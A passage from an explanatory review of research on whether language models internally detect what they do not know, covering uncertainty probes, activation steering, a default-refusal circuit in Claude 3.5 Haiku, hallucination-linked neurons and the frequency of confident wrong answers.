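to the logit of a word such as "unsure", where P(uncertain) is the probe's estimate and γ is a constant. On the low-accuracy questions, refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

This works like the third output that we added to the two-weight network. It proves that the researchers can use the information, but not that training had connected the information to the output and that this connection later failed. Both were base models, which aren't trained to decline to answer, so a refusal rate of 0% isn't surprising. The paper also doesn't report a refusal rate for factual questions. If γ were 50, a probe estimate of only 20% would add 10 to the logit, which might make the model refuse a question it could answer.

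When the researchers added the difference between the uncertain and factual averages to the hidden states of factual questions, the output changed in 99.75% of cases for Llama and 89.36% for Qwen. Llama fell into repetitive loops 55% of the time. Shifting the hidden states in this direction therefore affects behaviour, but it disrupts the answer and doesn't reliably produce an admission of ignorance.

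Liang and colleagues tried to train their model to use the signal. They added a small network that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer will be correct. When they trained the main network along with it, the small network's predictions had an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 96.4% for a linear probe on an unchanged network. The training had altered the hidden states that the predictions relied on, and the AUROC of distance fell from 99.4% to 72.8%.

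The point at which the signal appears may also limit how a model can use it. In one of the adapted models, distance separated trained from untrained identifiers with an AUROC above 95% only from layer 24 of 36 onwards. The AUROC reached 100% around layers 29 and 30, then fell to 72.5% in the last layer. A signal that appears this late can't influence processing in the earlier layers, but it could still affect which token the model writes next. A system could also process the question again with the result available.

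### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In at least one finished chatbot, a signal of this kind does affect the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the signal and traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

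The researchers found features that promote declining to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. The model therefore declines unless something about the question is familiar enough to switch the default off, so it doesn't need to detect each gap in its knowledge.

They tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Michael Batkin, and the model repeatedly claimed that he plays chess. This is causal evidence that the features control whether the model answers. But it comes from a few prompts in one model, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

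The same arrangement can fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which he did not write. The researchers think his name is familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model can't recall a paper of his. The signal affects the output as it should, but it reflects familiarity with the name, which is only rough evidence that the model has learned the particular fact someone asks for.

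This is evidence that detection and output are not generally disconnected. Ruscio and Thompson's bypass experiment used base models, whereas Claude had further training. Kang and colleagues found that training on "I don't know" answers makes a model abstain on unfamiliar questions only when those answers are paired with questions it can't answer. Further training may connect the base model's existing ability to detect familiarity to a refusal, but the Claude experiment did not observe this connection forming.

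*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reports, in Ruscio and Thompson's summary, that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons reliably predict hallucinations, and that these neurons are already present in base models. The prediction is a correlation, but the study also links the neurons causally to over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a request when the model shouldn't.

That result suggests that the neurons influence the decision to answer more than they detect ignorance. A neuron that makes a model accept a false premise could also make it supply an unknown date, and its activity would then predict hallucinations without measuring what the model has learned. To test this, researchers could change the neurons' activity on questions the model can and can't answer. The change should mainly affect the unanswerable questions if the neurons encode ignorance, but should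 also make the model comply with other bad requests if they encode compliance.

### Wrong answers with no sign of doubt

The errors that matter most for users are those in which the output shows no doubt. Liang and colleagues measured how common they are on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, counting a wrong answer as confident if its output entropy was below 0.1. In models with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, this happens once the top logit leads the next by about 5. If the leads on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with an average of m, the confident share is

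exp(−5/m).

The average lead was 0.86 for the Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion weights and 3.01 for the one with 14 billion. For these leads, the formula predicts that 0.3% and 19% of errors will be confident, and the measured shares were 0.3% and 21.2%. The larger model had a much lower error rate, 32% instead of 82%, but it made confident errors on about 7% of all questions, compared with about 0.2% for the smaller model.

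Entropy was almost useless for detecting confident wrong answers, with an AUROC of 54%. A linear probe on the hidden states reached 75%, even though the researchers had trained it only on less confident answers. So the hidden states contain information about these errors that the output probabilities don't show, but not enough to identify them reliably. The paper infers that about 25% of confident hallucinations lack any internal signal. That doesn't follow, because AUROC measures how well a score ranks pairs of answers, not how many answers have a signal.

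Some of these errors may come from common misconceptions the model has learned, rather than from gaps in its knowledge. The model can retrieve a misconception in the same way as a fact. Liang and colleagues give this as a limitation of their method, because the hidden state may then be close to a stored answer that is false.
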